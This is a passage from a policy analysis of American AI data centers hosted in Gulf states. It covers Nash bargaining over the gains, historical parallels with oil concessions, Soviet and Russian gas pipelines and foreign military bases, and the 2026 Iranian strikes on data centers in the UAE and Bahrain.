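### How the two sides divide the gain

Possible losses show how much pressure each side can apply, but not what terms they will agree on. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict this in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Let V be the total value of a deal, and let A and H be what the American side and the host would each get without one. A and H are their outside options. The gain from agreeing is V − A − H. Nash's solution gives each side its outside option plus half of that gain, so the American side gets:

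A + (V − A − H)/2

Nash required a solution to meet a few conditions, such as leaving no gain unused and treating identical parties alike. He proved that only the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets them all. In practice, a more patient or more skillful government might get more than half.

The formula is easiest to apply at year 4, before anyone has bought the new chips. They would cost $20 billion and earn $38 billion, so V is $18 billion. Suppose that if the talks fail, the host keeps the old chips running for two more years at a quarter of their normal earnings, which gives it $3 billion. The American side sends the new chips to another site but has to wait for that site. In the Carnegie model, each year of delay costs about $5 billion for a gigawatt, so a one-year wait leaves the American side with $13 billion.

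| Wait for another site | American outside option | Gain from agreeing | American side gets | Host gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $13 billion | $2 billion | $14 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 years | $8 billion | $7 billion | $11.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

Each additional year that American companies would have to wait for power and a building elsewhere moves $2.5 billion from the American side to the host. If another site were ready immediately, the two sides would have nothing to gain from a deal, and the chips would go there. The host's bargaining power at this point comes less from the chips it already has than from the length of that wait.

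### Where else could each side go?

The obvious alternative for American companies is to build at home, but this has become harder. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection can now reach seven years. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called worries about finding enough American power "overblown" in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* and blamed regulation for much of the problem. Thirteen months later, they and Teddy Tawil concluded in a Carnegie report that the United States could not build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

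Equipment shortages and local opposition may add to the delays. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign equipment could make the shortage worse, according to AGSI. Local opposition to data centers now includes 54% of Republicans and almost 70% of Democrats. Some counties have already suspended new construction, and some state legislatures are considering statewide bans.

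These problems make building in the United States a less attractive alternative, but it was a strong one to begin with. Before accounting for the war with Iran, the Carnegie researchers estimated that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 months in the UAE. Developers can also choose American states that welcome them, at least for now.

American companies that can't build at home have alternatives to the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay lowers a site's value by about 5.5%, so sites in Finland, Canada and India must be worth at most about 5.5% less than an American site without the delay. The UAE's prewar advantage over the United States was 3.5%, so its advantage over any of those three countries was at most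 about 9%. The Gulf is harder to replace as a source of money than as a location, because its governments invest in the projects they host.

The host has fewer alternatives than the owner. The AI chips China made in 2025 probably had only 1% to 4% of the total computing power of those the United States made, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that share to fall in 2026. CSIS nevertheless considers China a viable alternative for Gulf states. Open models would help a host keep using its existing chips, but would not get it any new ones.

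In Nash's formula, a Chinese offer helps the host even if the host never accepts it. If the offer raised the host's outside option from $3 billion to $5 billion, the host's share of the American deal would rise by $1 billion. But in 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that an option to leave for good may have no effect on a deal unless it is better than the deal itself. In that case, a $5 billion Chinese offer would help a host that expected $4 billion from the Americans, but not one that expected $9 billion.

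### Who has the stronger hand?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in 2025 that Washington could drive a hard bargain with the Gulf. China could not make enough advanced chips for its own market, and allies such as Canada and Norway had plenty of energy. American developers were trying to buy every chip they could find, so others would quickly buy any chip that Washington withheld from the Gulf.

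CSIS emphasizes American dependence more. It argues that the Gulf states are becoming indispensable to expanding AI because they have cheap energy and few regulatory obstacles, while the United States is short of grid capacity. The United States would rely on the Gulf for rapid growth, and the Gulf would rely on the United States for technology. CSIS calls this "asymmetric interdependence" but does not say which side would lose more if the relationship ended.

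These views differ mainly over what is scarce. Washington can refuse a host and lose almost nothing if chips are scarce, but it loses much more if power is scarce, because the refused chips may have to wait for a building. There is evidence for both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of computing. The rental shortage of 2026 does not settle the question, because a company needs both chips and power to rent out more capacity.

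In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that computing power alone gives a host much leverage. A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. Leicht thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of the world's computing power in the best case, including the equivalent of about 2 million H100s through 2026. By December 2026, G42 had finished buildings for only 200 MW, far too little to run 2 million H100s. European plans would reach perhaps 2% of the world's computing power. Even a host with enough chips would have to keep replacing them as they age, and its supplier could refuse to sell it more.

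Leicht sees some ways around this problem. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so a host with a large share of today's capacity could use it to bargain for the next chips. It could also change sides in a severe conflict between the United States and China, taking its chips with it, although Leicht considers this "strategic suicide" in ordinary times. The most lasting advantage would be getting new chips running quickly when other countries can't. The bargaining example supports this, because the longer the wait for sites elsewhere, the larger the host's share.

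For now, the United States has more leverage. The Gulf hosts very little of the world's computing power, several other countries are almost as attractive to build in, and no other supplier could replace American chips at scale. The host would gain leverage if it ran several gigawatts of computing capacity and American companies faced waits of three years or more elsewhere.

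## How did earlier mutual dependences between states turn out?

Oil concessions, gas pipelines and military bases have put costly assets of one state or its companies within another state's reach. Many of these arrangements worked for decades before one side broke or rewrote them. They suggest how long a hostage can restrain a government and what weakens that restraint. No published source seems to compare all three with hosted compute.

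### Oil concessions

Under an oil concession, a government gave a foreign company the right to look for oil across a large territory, often for decades, in return for royalties or a share of the profits. The company invested in wells, pipelines and refineries, which the host could seize. But a few Western companies controlled most of the tankers and most of the access to customers abroad, so they could stop a host from selling the oil it had taken.

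Iran tested that power in March 1951, when its parliament voted to nationalize the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) compares Iran with Saudi Arabia, which produced almost as much oil by the late 1940s. Iran received only 27% of the oil revenue it shared with Britain, while Saudi Arabia received 62% of what it shared with the United States. Britain had ruled out an equal split. After the vote, the British navy enforced an embargo on Iranian oil. In 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and in 1954 Western companies returned as part of a consortium.

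Aramco, the American oil company in Saudi Arabia, agreed in December 1950 to split its profits equally with the Saudi government. The king had asked whether Aramco's US income tax could go to him instead, and in large part it did, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost of keeping Saudi Arabia satisfied. Saudi Arabia began to take over Aramco only in 1974 and finished in 1980. A comparison of two countries can't prove that a better split delays seizure, especially as Iranians had many other grievances against Britain. But Aramco's owners had more than twenty years after the agreement to earn back their investment.

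The punishment of Iran also affected governments outside the dispute. Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that Mexico's nationalization in 1938 and Iran's in 1951 discouraged others because the companies had shown that they could shut a host out of world markets. In 1971 Algeria and Libya took over foreign oil assets and kept selling oil. Other producers learned that the companies could no longer block a host's sales, and many followed. Hosts could seize wells as easily in 1951 as in 1971, but by 1971 they could also sell the oil afterward.

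In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that nationalizations between 1960 and 2002 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In their model, the government can't commit to leaving the company alone, and the company can't commit to paying high taxes. As a result, the government seizes the company when prices are high, even though this wastes some of the oil's value. In the trust game described earlier, a hostage worth 7 deters cheating that would gain 6, but not if a price boom raises that gain to 8. A shortage of computing power could tempt a host state in the same way.

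These patterns explain waves of nationalization better than they explain single decisions. Mahdavi also finds that high prices, undemocratic government and recent takeovers elsewhere make nationalization more likely. But the resulting model put the probability at only 4.8% for Bolivia in 2006, the year it nationalized, and at 0.28% for Uganda in 2012. Nationalizations are rare, with only 45 in the oil industry since the 1930s, so even a good model will give low probabilities in most years.

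### Why expropriations peaked and then declined

The oil takeovers were part of a broader wave. Kobrin counted all forced sales and seizures of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year as a single "act". Developing countries carried out 83 acts in 1975, the peak year, but only 17 in 1979 and at most five in any year of the 1980s. This count gives the takeover of many small tea estates the same weight as the takeover of a giant copper company. The value of what was taken would be more useful, but GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that complete figures for American losses were virtually impossible to get.

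A few governments carried out most of the expropriations. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, attributes 374 of 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 to 28 governments, out of more than 300 that held power in 79 countries. (The total of 598 is slightly higher than Kobrin's.) These 28 seized foreign companies in every major sector, including manufacturing. Nineteen had taken power by force or after a violent struggle for independence.

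Kobrin offered four reasons for the decline:

- By 1976 governments had already nationalized almost all of the most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining.
- Memories of colonial rule were fading, and governments took a more practical view of foreign investment.
- Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they no longer needed to own them.
- Oil shocks and debt had made poorer countries more dependent on foreign capital.

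*The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (Minor, 1994) extended the data and found support for both the predicted decline in expropriations and Kobrin's reasons for it. Expropriations rose again after the mid-1990s, mainly in mining and oil, but stayed well below their 1970s level.

Kennedy accepts much of this list but disputes how Kobrin weighed it. Kobrin thought growing skill in regulation mattered most. But Iran could regulate foreign companies about as well as any developing country, and its new government still seized them on a large scale in 1979 and 1980. The revolutionaries wanted to remove the Shah's foreign allies and did not base the decision on profit and loss. Kennedy also doubts that dependence on foreign capital protects investors for long, because resentment of dependence had driven the mass expropriations.

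Technology that the host could not replace probably helped protect investors in industries where products kept changing, as Kobrin's later work on manufacturing suggests. In oil, however, many governments took ownership and then hired foreign companies to keep producing. Brazil, Nigeria and the UAE all rely on outside operators in this way, according to Mahdavi. The companies' skills let them keep some of their income, but they still lost their property. A host state could try the same with a cluster by taking ownership and inviting the American operator to stay for a fee. Washington could forbid the operator to accept, whereas by the 1970s no single government could stop every oil company from working for a state that had nationalized its fields.

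Kennedy's argument is the more worrying one for hosted compute. A hostage restrains a government that weighs gains and losses, but a new government may see the partnership as a humiliation. The ruling families of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have held power for generations, and nothing in the present deals suggests that they see it that way. But the deals will bind later rulers only if those rulers also want American chips.

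### Gas pipelines to Europe

The Soviet Union began selling gas to Western Europe in 1968. Under a 1970 agreement, West German companies supplied steel pipe on credit and Moscow repaid the loans with gas. A finished pipeline has little use except to carry gas between the same seller and buyers, and either side can disrupt the trade if the seller closes the valves or the buyers stop paying.

In the early 1980s the United States and its European allies disagreed about whether mutual dependence made the gas trade with the Soviet Union safe. The Soviet Union was planning a pipeline about 4,500 km long, from the Urengoy field in Siberia to its western border, to carry about 32 billion cubic meters of gas a year. Washington argued that the pipeline would give Moscow hard currency and a way to put pressure on Western Europe. European governments replied that Moscow needed their money as much as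 they needed its gas.

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned the sale of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European manufacturers that used American licenses. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor their contracts anyway. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline, partly with its own compressors. With the extended ban, as with today's chip controls, the United States claimed authority over machines abroad because they contained American technology. The ban failed because allied governments protected their companies and the Soviet Union could make substitutes, though worse ones. No country can yet make substitutes for advanced AI chips at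 scale.

Gas kept flowing through the last years of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Long contracts, often for twenty years or more, gave both sides a reason to keep the trade going. The main interruptions, for a few days in January 2006 and about two weeks in January 2009, came from disputes between Russia and Ukraine, whose territory the pipelines crossed. Russia then built routes around Ukraine, including Nord Stream, which ran under the Baltic Sea to Germany and could carry 55 billion cubic metres a year from 2012. The new routes made deliveries to Germany more secure, but they also let Russia put pressure on Ukraine with less risk to its own sales further west.

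In 2021 the European Union imported about 155 billion cubic metres of Russian gas, 140 billion of it by pipeline. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports and close to 40% of the gas it consumed, according to the International Energy Agency. Russia earned roughly $55 billion that year from pipeline gas sales to all customers, around a tenth of its export income. It earned about three times as much from oil.

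Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In April Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut off Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in rubles under a new Russian procedure. It later cut off other customers too. Gazprom reduced flows through Nord Stream in June and again in July, blaming problems with turbines, and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline four weeks later. Russia's pipeline deliveries to the EU fell to about 60 billion cubic metres in 2022 and 25 billion in 2023.

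### Why restraint failed in 2022

The simplest explanation is that the hostage was too small. Gas money mattered to Moscow, but its leaders cared more about controlling Ukraine. No earlier Soviet or Russian government had stood to gain so much from a break with Western Europe, so fifty years of reliable deliveries had not shown that the hostage would restrain a government with a strong reason to cheat.

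Russia's financial loss from cutting supplies also came late. As Russia reduced deliveries, Europe's benchmark gas price rose from an average of about €47 per megawatt-hour in 2021 to more than €120 in 2022. At those prices, the 60 bcm that Russia delivered by pipeline in 2022 was worth more than the 140 bcm it delivered the year before, although Gazprom's contract prices did not exactly match the benchmark. In 2023, when both volume and price were low, Gazprom reported a loss of about 629 billion rubles, its first annual loss in more than two decades.

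By the time of the cutoffs, Russia had less to protect. Western governments had frozen roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves soon after the invasion, so the threat of freezing them could no longer deter Moscow. In March the European Commission proposed cutting imports of Russian gas by two thirds within a year. Russia could therefore expect the trade to shrink whatever it did, which removed much of the reason for restraint. The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a similar point about war in general in his theory of trade expectations.

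Europe had been the more restrained partner. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU imposed sanctions but largely spared the gas trade, and a year later European companies agreed to help build a second Nord Stream pipeline. Europe was very sensitive to a cutoff, as its 2022 energy bills showed, but less vulnerable than Moscow probably expected. Europe bought liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere, used less energy and opened new import terminals within months. Russia had no pipelines that could take its western Siberian gas to China instead.

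Russia and Ukraine's dependence on each other preserved one part of their trade, but it did not keep them at peace. Russia kept sending gas across Ukraine, and paying Ukraine for transit, until their contract expired on January 1, 2025, almost three years into the war. Each government was trying to defeat the other, but neither stood to gain enough from closing the pipeline to do it sooner.

### Military bases as incomplete contracts

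A state that builds a military base abroad spends money on runways, fuel tanks and barracks that it can't take home, while the host keeps sovereignty over the land. The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt studied such arrangements in *Contracting States* (2009), drawing on Grossman and Hart's work on contracts that can't cover every situation.

The theory in Spruyt's *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009) distinguishes use rights, which let a state benefit from an asset, from control rights, which let it decide what happens to the asset. Residual rights of control cover whatever the contract leaves open. In a typical base agreement, the visiting state gets a use right and the host keeps the residual rights, so the host can demand more when the two renegotiate, even if it is much weaker militarily. The agreement should last while both sides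 gain from it or while neither has another partner. Promises are hardest to believe when they come from the side that holds the residual rights, because it will have the advantage later.

Hosts have used this advantage to win political concessions as well as rent. In 1961 the United States backed a United Nations resolution calling for reform in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. According to Cooley's *Base Politics* (2005), Portugal's prime minister, António Salazar, threatened American access to bases in the Azores, and Washington changed its position early the next year. Portugal then left the future of the bases unsettled through the 1960s to keep its leverage, much as a state hosting AI compute could delay permits for the next phase of a data center campus.

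Uzbekistan shows what can happen when the host finds another partner. The United States began using the Karshi-Khanabad air base in 2001 for its war in Afghanistan. It paid $15 million for the airfield, and in 2002 it provided $257 million in military equipment, security aid and export credits. In 2004 the State Department withdrew $18 million of aid over human rights abuses, but a month later the Defense Department awarded Uzbekistan $21 million. Relations collapsed in 2005, after Uzbek forces killed hundreds of demonstrators and the United States backed an airlift of Uzbek refugees. The Uzbek government used a clause in the base agreement to give the Americans 180 days to leave. According to Spruyt, Russia had signaled that it would offer security ties with less interference in Uzbekistan's internal affairs.

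### Manas, 2001 to 2014

The eviction left the United States more dependent on Manas, an air base in neighboring Kyrgyzstan. The base also mattered to Kyrgyzstan, where Cooley estimated that its fees and the business it generated made up 5% to 10% of the economy. American rent at Manas rose in two steps.

| Year | What happened | Annual rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The first agreement | About $2 million |
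| 2006 | A new president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, demanded far more after the loss of the Uzbek base | $17.4 million |
| 2009 | Bakiyev announced that the base would close, then agreed to keep it as a "transit center" | $60 million |

Bakiyev made his 2009 announcement in Moscow on the day Russia promised Kyrgyzstan about $2 billion in loans and a $150 million grant. Parliament approved the closure, and the government gave the United States 180 days to leave. Before the deadline, the two sides agreed on the higher rent, and the United States promised about $118 million more for the airport, development and security aid.

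Under the Nash formula, the host gains half of any shift in the two sides' alternatives, so a rent increase of $42.6 million a year implies that the alternatives shifted in its favor by about $85 million a year. The Russian grant, spread over five years, accounts for $30 million a year of that. The rest would have to come from the cheap loans and from the growing American war in Afghanistan, which made the base harder to replace. Kyrgyzstan also did better than it would under the formula, because it received the Russian grant and kept the American base.

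A revolt overthrew Bakiyev in April 2010, and many Kyrgyz resented the base because they thought its fuel contracts had enriched his family. In 2013 parliament voted to end the agreement despite the higher rent, and American forces left in June 2014 as the war wound down.

Changes of government ended several other base agreements. The United States lost Wheelus Air Base after Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969, and its listening posts in northern Iran after the revolution of 1979. Both new governments also seized foreign companies, so each change of regime destroyed several kinds of hostage at once. Cooley argues that established democracies are safer hosts because their institutions back an agreement. Spain, for example, withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2004 but still let the United States use Spanish bases for the war. But the Philippine Senate, newly independent after the Marcos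 dictatorship, ended the American lease at Subic Bay in 1991. Cooley would answer that new democracies are less safe than established ones. On this view, the Gulf monarchies are riskier hosts than Canada, however well they treat American companies now.

A visiting state can also break the bargain. After 1991, Russia leased bases and other facilities from former Soviet republics instead of retaking them by force, as many had feared it would. *Imperial Wreckage* (Cooley 2000) treated these leases as a successful way to divide the rights to such assets. Kazakhstan still leases the Baikonur launch site to Russia. In 2010, Ukraine extended Russia's naval lease in Crimea to 2042 in return for cheaper gas. But in 2014, Russia annexed the peninsula and canceled the discount.

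### How close are the parallels?

The table compares the three cases with hosted compute. The compute entries come from the estimates in earlier sections, and the comparison is an inference.

| | Oil concession | Gas pipeline | Military base | Hosted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | Decades | Decades | Decades for runways, but often only years of military need | About 4 years before chips need replacing, 15 for buildings |
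| Mobility | Almost none | None | Troops and aircraft can leave, runways can't | Chips can leave if the host allows it, buildings can't |
| Can the host replace foreign inputs? | Yes, with hired contractors and trained staff | Europe replaced Russian gas with other fuel, at high cost | Mostly, though it needs another source of rent | Models partly, advanced chips hardly at all |
| Alternative sites | Other oil-producing countries | Few other routes, but liquefied gas can come by ship | Few near any given war | Several countries, usually after a wait |
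| Usefulness after seizure | High, if the host can sell the oil | Low without both gas and customers | Moderate, as an airport or for another military | Perhaps a quarter of normal earnings, falling as chips age |

Oil is the closest parallel for the danger of seizure, except that a seized cluster would depend on a supply of new chips, unlike a seized oil field. Oil producers also felt that the oil had always belonged to them, which no host state can claim about American chips. The lesson of 1971 could still apply if a host seized a cluster and used Chinese chips to keep it competitive. Other hosts would then learn that they could survive an American cutoff, and the threat of one would no longer protect any foreign cluster.

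The analogy with Russian gas fails mainly on price. Russia could sell less gas for more money because it supplied so much of Europe's demand. A host that shut down a cluster could not make up the loss this way, because the Gulf has too few chips to move prices much, and Washington would not profit from a shortage either. Both sides would therefore feel the losses from a break sooner than Moscow did. As with gas, though, economic losses may not stop a government that has decided to fight over something else, such as Taiwan or Iran.

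Military bases are the best guide to everyday bargaining, but a base involves only a tenant government and a host, while hosted compute also involves a company. The United States paid the rent at Manas, and $60 million was trivial compared with the cost of the war. An AI company has to recover its rent from customers, so it would leave sooner. Residual rights are also more divided in hosted compute. The host holds them over land and power, and Washington holds them over chips and models, so either government can reopen the bargain. At a base, the host has most of the advantage.

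## What happens to the bargain when a third state attacks the data centers?

Foreign oil companies and Europe's gas buyers had to worry mainly about the government on the other side of the contract. In the Gulf, the United States and its hosts also have to worry about Iran, which is not party to any of the AI agreements but can reach the data centers with drones and missiles. The owner of a hostage may therefore lose it to an outsider's attack even if both partners keep their agreements.

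### The attacks of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Iran also damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that some residents could not reach their bank accounts or pay for taxis.

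Iranian state media said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The IRGC also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike. G42 was one of two non-American companies on the list, according to Responsible Statecraft.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times reported that two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Iran is not known to have struck the campus.

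A truce began on April 8 but broke down in July. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported the IRGC's July 21 claim that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. In *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the IRGC called the attack a response to American strikes on a nuclear power plant construction site and also cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence.

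In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A zone is a group of data centers meant to keep working if another zone fails. Data held only in Bahrain was lost too. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its backups to withstand.

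In early December, peace talks had stalled and the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### When an outsider can destroy the hostage

The risk of an attack makes a hostage less effective, as accidents do in the trust game, because good behavior no longer keeps it safe. An attack that destroys the hostage weakens the bargain further. If Iran destroyed an American-owned cluster in Abu Dhabi, Washington could stop supplying chips to the UAE without fear of losing that cluster. The prospect of rebuilding might still restrain Washington, but only if an American company wanted to rebuild.

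The host's promise not to seize a cluster or cut its power also becomes less valuable. Even if the UAE keeps that promise, a third state's attack could prevent the owner from getting the cluster back intact.

War also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that the host is secretly pressuring an operator by cutting its power. In peacetime, an honest host might have a serious outage in 2% of months, so an outage would raise Washington's suspicion from 10% to about 85%. If war damage causes outages in 40% of months, an outage would raise it to only 22%. If Washington punished the host for every wartime outage, it would be punishing an honest host almost four times out of five, but excusing every outage would let a dishonest host cheat freely.

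Power cuts, slow permits and late deliveries are harder for the host and owner states to interpret than a missile strike. Blockades of the Strait of Hormuz, first by Iran and later by the United States, delayed hardware shipments to the Gulf, according to DW. Abu Dhabi might not be able to tell such a delay from deliberate pressure. No published source seems to accuse either government of using the war as cover, but there would also be no accusations if the cover had worked.

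By threatening Stargate UAE, Iran gained a hostage of its own. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observed that data centers "can be held hostage", and the April video fits that description. The campus is valuable to both partners but useless to Iran, so Iran has no temptation to keep it. But Iran can use the threat only while the campus is standing, which may be one reason it hasn't attacked.

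The Gulf host states made the damage worse by having required certain public data to stay within their borders. When cloud companies advised customers to move their data elsewhere after the March strikes, Gulf governments could not legally do so, according to Responsible Statecraft.

### Would American clusters draw Washington into defending the host?

A tripwire is a small force whose destruction would draw a larger power into a war. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the Western troops in Berlin. They could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out. American clusters might protect a host in the same way.

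No published source seems to make that argument in full, but several come close. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argued that data centers were taking over some of the "quiet work that bases once signaled" as the United States reduced its forces in the Middle East. Just before the war, CSIS predicted that computing power would bind Washington to the Gulf more tightly than American policy acknowledged. Brookings warns that the United States might have to take on new defense commitments if it came to depend on training clusters abroad.

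The best-known version of the idea concerns Taiwan. Around 2000, the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's chip industry served as a "silicon shield". He reasoned that China and the United States both needed the chips, so China would hesitate to attack and the United States would have a strong reason to intervene. Taiwan now makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

The Gulf has little of either kind of protection. Iran does not depend on American clusters in the UAE or Bahrain, so it can destroy them without hurting its own economy. And the Gulf still has too few AI chips for their loss to do the United States much harm. Taiwan's protection may be weakening too, because Washington has paid chipmakers to build factories in the United States. The ban on foreign AI data centers that President Trump was considering in November would similarly give Washington less reason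 to defend the Gulf.

Clusters are also weaker tripwires than troops. Insurance can cover some of a building's loss, and a cloud company can move customers' work elsewhere. After the March strikes, AWS advised its customers to consider leaving the region, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Even troops may not be reliable tripwires. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small deployments rarely deter an attack, because they can't change its outcome and the soldiers' deaths may not bring in a larger force.

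### Abandonment and entrapment

In a 1984 article, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that states have about their allies. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags the state into a war over interests the state does not share. A state can reduce the risk of abandonment by committing itself more firmly to the alliance, but this usually increases the risk of entrapment.

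In the tripwire argument, the host fears abandonment and uses American clusters to guard against it, which raises Washington's risk of entrapment. In 2026 the hosts were entrapped instead. The Gulf states had lobbied against the war, and the United States did not consult them before it began, according to Responsible Statecraft. Pakistan brokered the April truce, reportedly without Gulf governments taking part in the talks.

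American technology seems to have attracted attacks instead of deterring them. Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) quotes Andrew Reddie, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Both CSIS and Responsible Statecraft write that the AWS cloud that served Gulf banks also processed targeting data for the American military, though neither shows that it did so in the buildings Iran hit.

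CSIS reports that advisers to Gulf rulers now ask whether siding with Washington made them safer or made them targets. It notes that Iran attacked the UAE more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, which had kept more distance from Washington. But the UAE also had the closest ties to Israel, so its AI deals may not explain the difference.

The Gulf states also began to fear abandonment. By late June they had lost faith in the American security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). They therefore faced both of Snyder's dangers at once, even though greater exposure to one is supposed to reduce the risk of the other somewhat.

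### What American conduct shows

The strongest evidence for a tripwire is CNN's report that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to strikes on data centers in the Gulf. But Washington had already started the war for other reasons, and when heavy fighting resumed in July, the American military said it was striking Iran to protect commercial shipping. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) concludes that the AI deals did not commit the United States to defending the Gulf and that the hosts were left with the consequences of an American-led war.

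Washington gave the UAE easier access to chips in July, but no published source seems to report a new American commitment to defend the data centers.

None of this rules out a tripwire effect. American forces were already in the region and at war, so it is impossible to isolate the data centers' effect. The sites Iran hit were also ordinary cloud facilities, and losing a gigawatt cluster in the middle of training a leading American model would be far more serious for Washington. A fair test would require an attack on such a cluster while the United States was at peace with the attacker. For now, a host would be unwise to count on American clusters for protection.

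### The UAE spreads its bets

The UAE has started to protect its data centers itself. In September, sources told Reuters that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials were also considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains. Other likely measures include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

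Some analysts had called for similar changes. In the first week of the war, Marks warned in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that concentrated infrastructure "invites concentrated risk". He cited the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which cut output by 5.7 million barrels a day in one morning, though Aramco recovered because it had spare capacity and reserves.

Spreading a hostage over several sites does not always make it a better bond. Suppose a hostage must be worth more than 6 to keep its giver honest, and each site independently has a 20% chance of being destroyed.

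| Total value of the hostage | Chance that enough survives at one site | Chance that enough survives across five equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 74% |
| 15 | 80% | 94% |

A hostage of 15 still works after losing two of its five sites, but a hostage of 8 fails if it loses more than one. Dispersal therefore helps most when the partners have invested much more than the minimum. Smaller and better protected sites might also be less attractive targets, which would make either hostage more likely to survive.

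The redesign would also make operators in protected sites rely on the host for air defense as well as for power and permits. The host would depend more on the United States, because much of the UAE's missile defense is American-made and needs American interceptors. A server hall inside a mountain would be even harder to repurpose than one in the desert, so whoever paid for it would be more exposed to holdup.

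### Did the strikes frighten investors away?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran failed to make investors doubt the Gulf, which still has patient state money, cheap energy and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, where the chip industry grew despite decades of Chinese threats, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody has bombed a Taiwanese chip factory.

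Soliman also believes the Gulf can defend its data centers. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war. About 95% had failed to hit anything, but there were still 403 hits. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker needs only 14 to have a better-than-even chance of hitting a given site. One hit would not destroy a large campus, but Brookings points out that losing transformers, generators or cooling equipment can take a large cluster offline. It concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a cluster's physical safety, and that even costly defenses may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

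Both can be right, because investors may accept a risk that nobody can remove. Soliman wrote before the July attack and before Amazon gave up on the lost data, but most later evidence supports his prediction that building would continue. Alhurra found no signs of a large-scale pullback when the fighting resumed in July. Humain placed its latest order for Nvidia chips in October and signed for its state loans in November. By December the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were complete, and their developer was about to deliver another 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj.

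Much of this money comes from the host states. Private investors have been more divided. Pure DC, a British data center developer, paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi and on its other projects in the region. The asset manager Brookfield is going ahead with a $20 billion project in Qatar, but its partner is Qatar's state investment fund. Most large American technology companies had said little about their plans by May. Soliman notes that Gulf states often reduce these companies' risk by supplying the capital.

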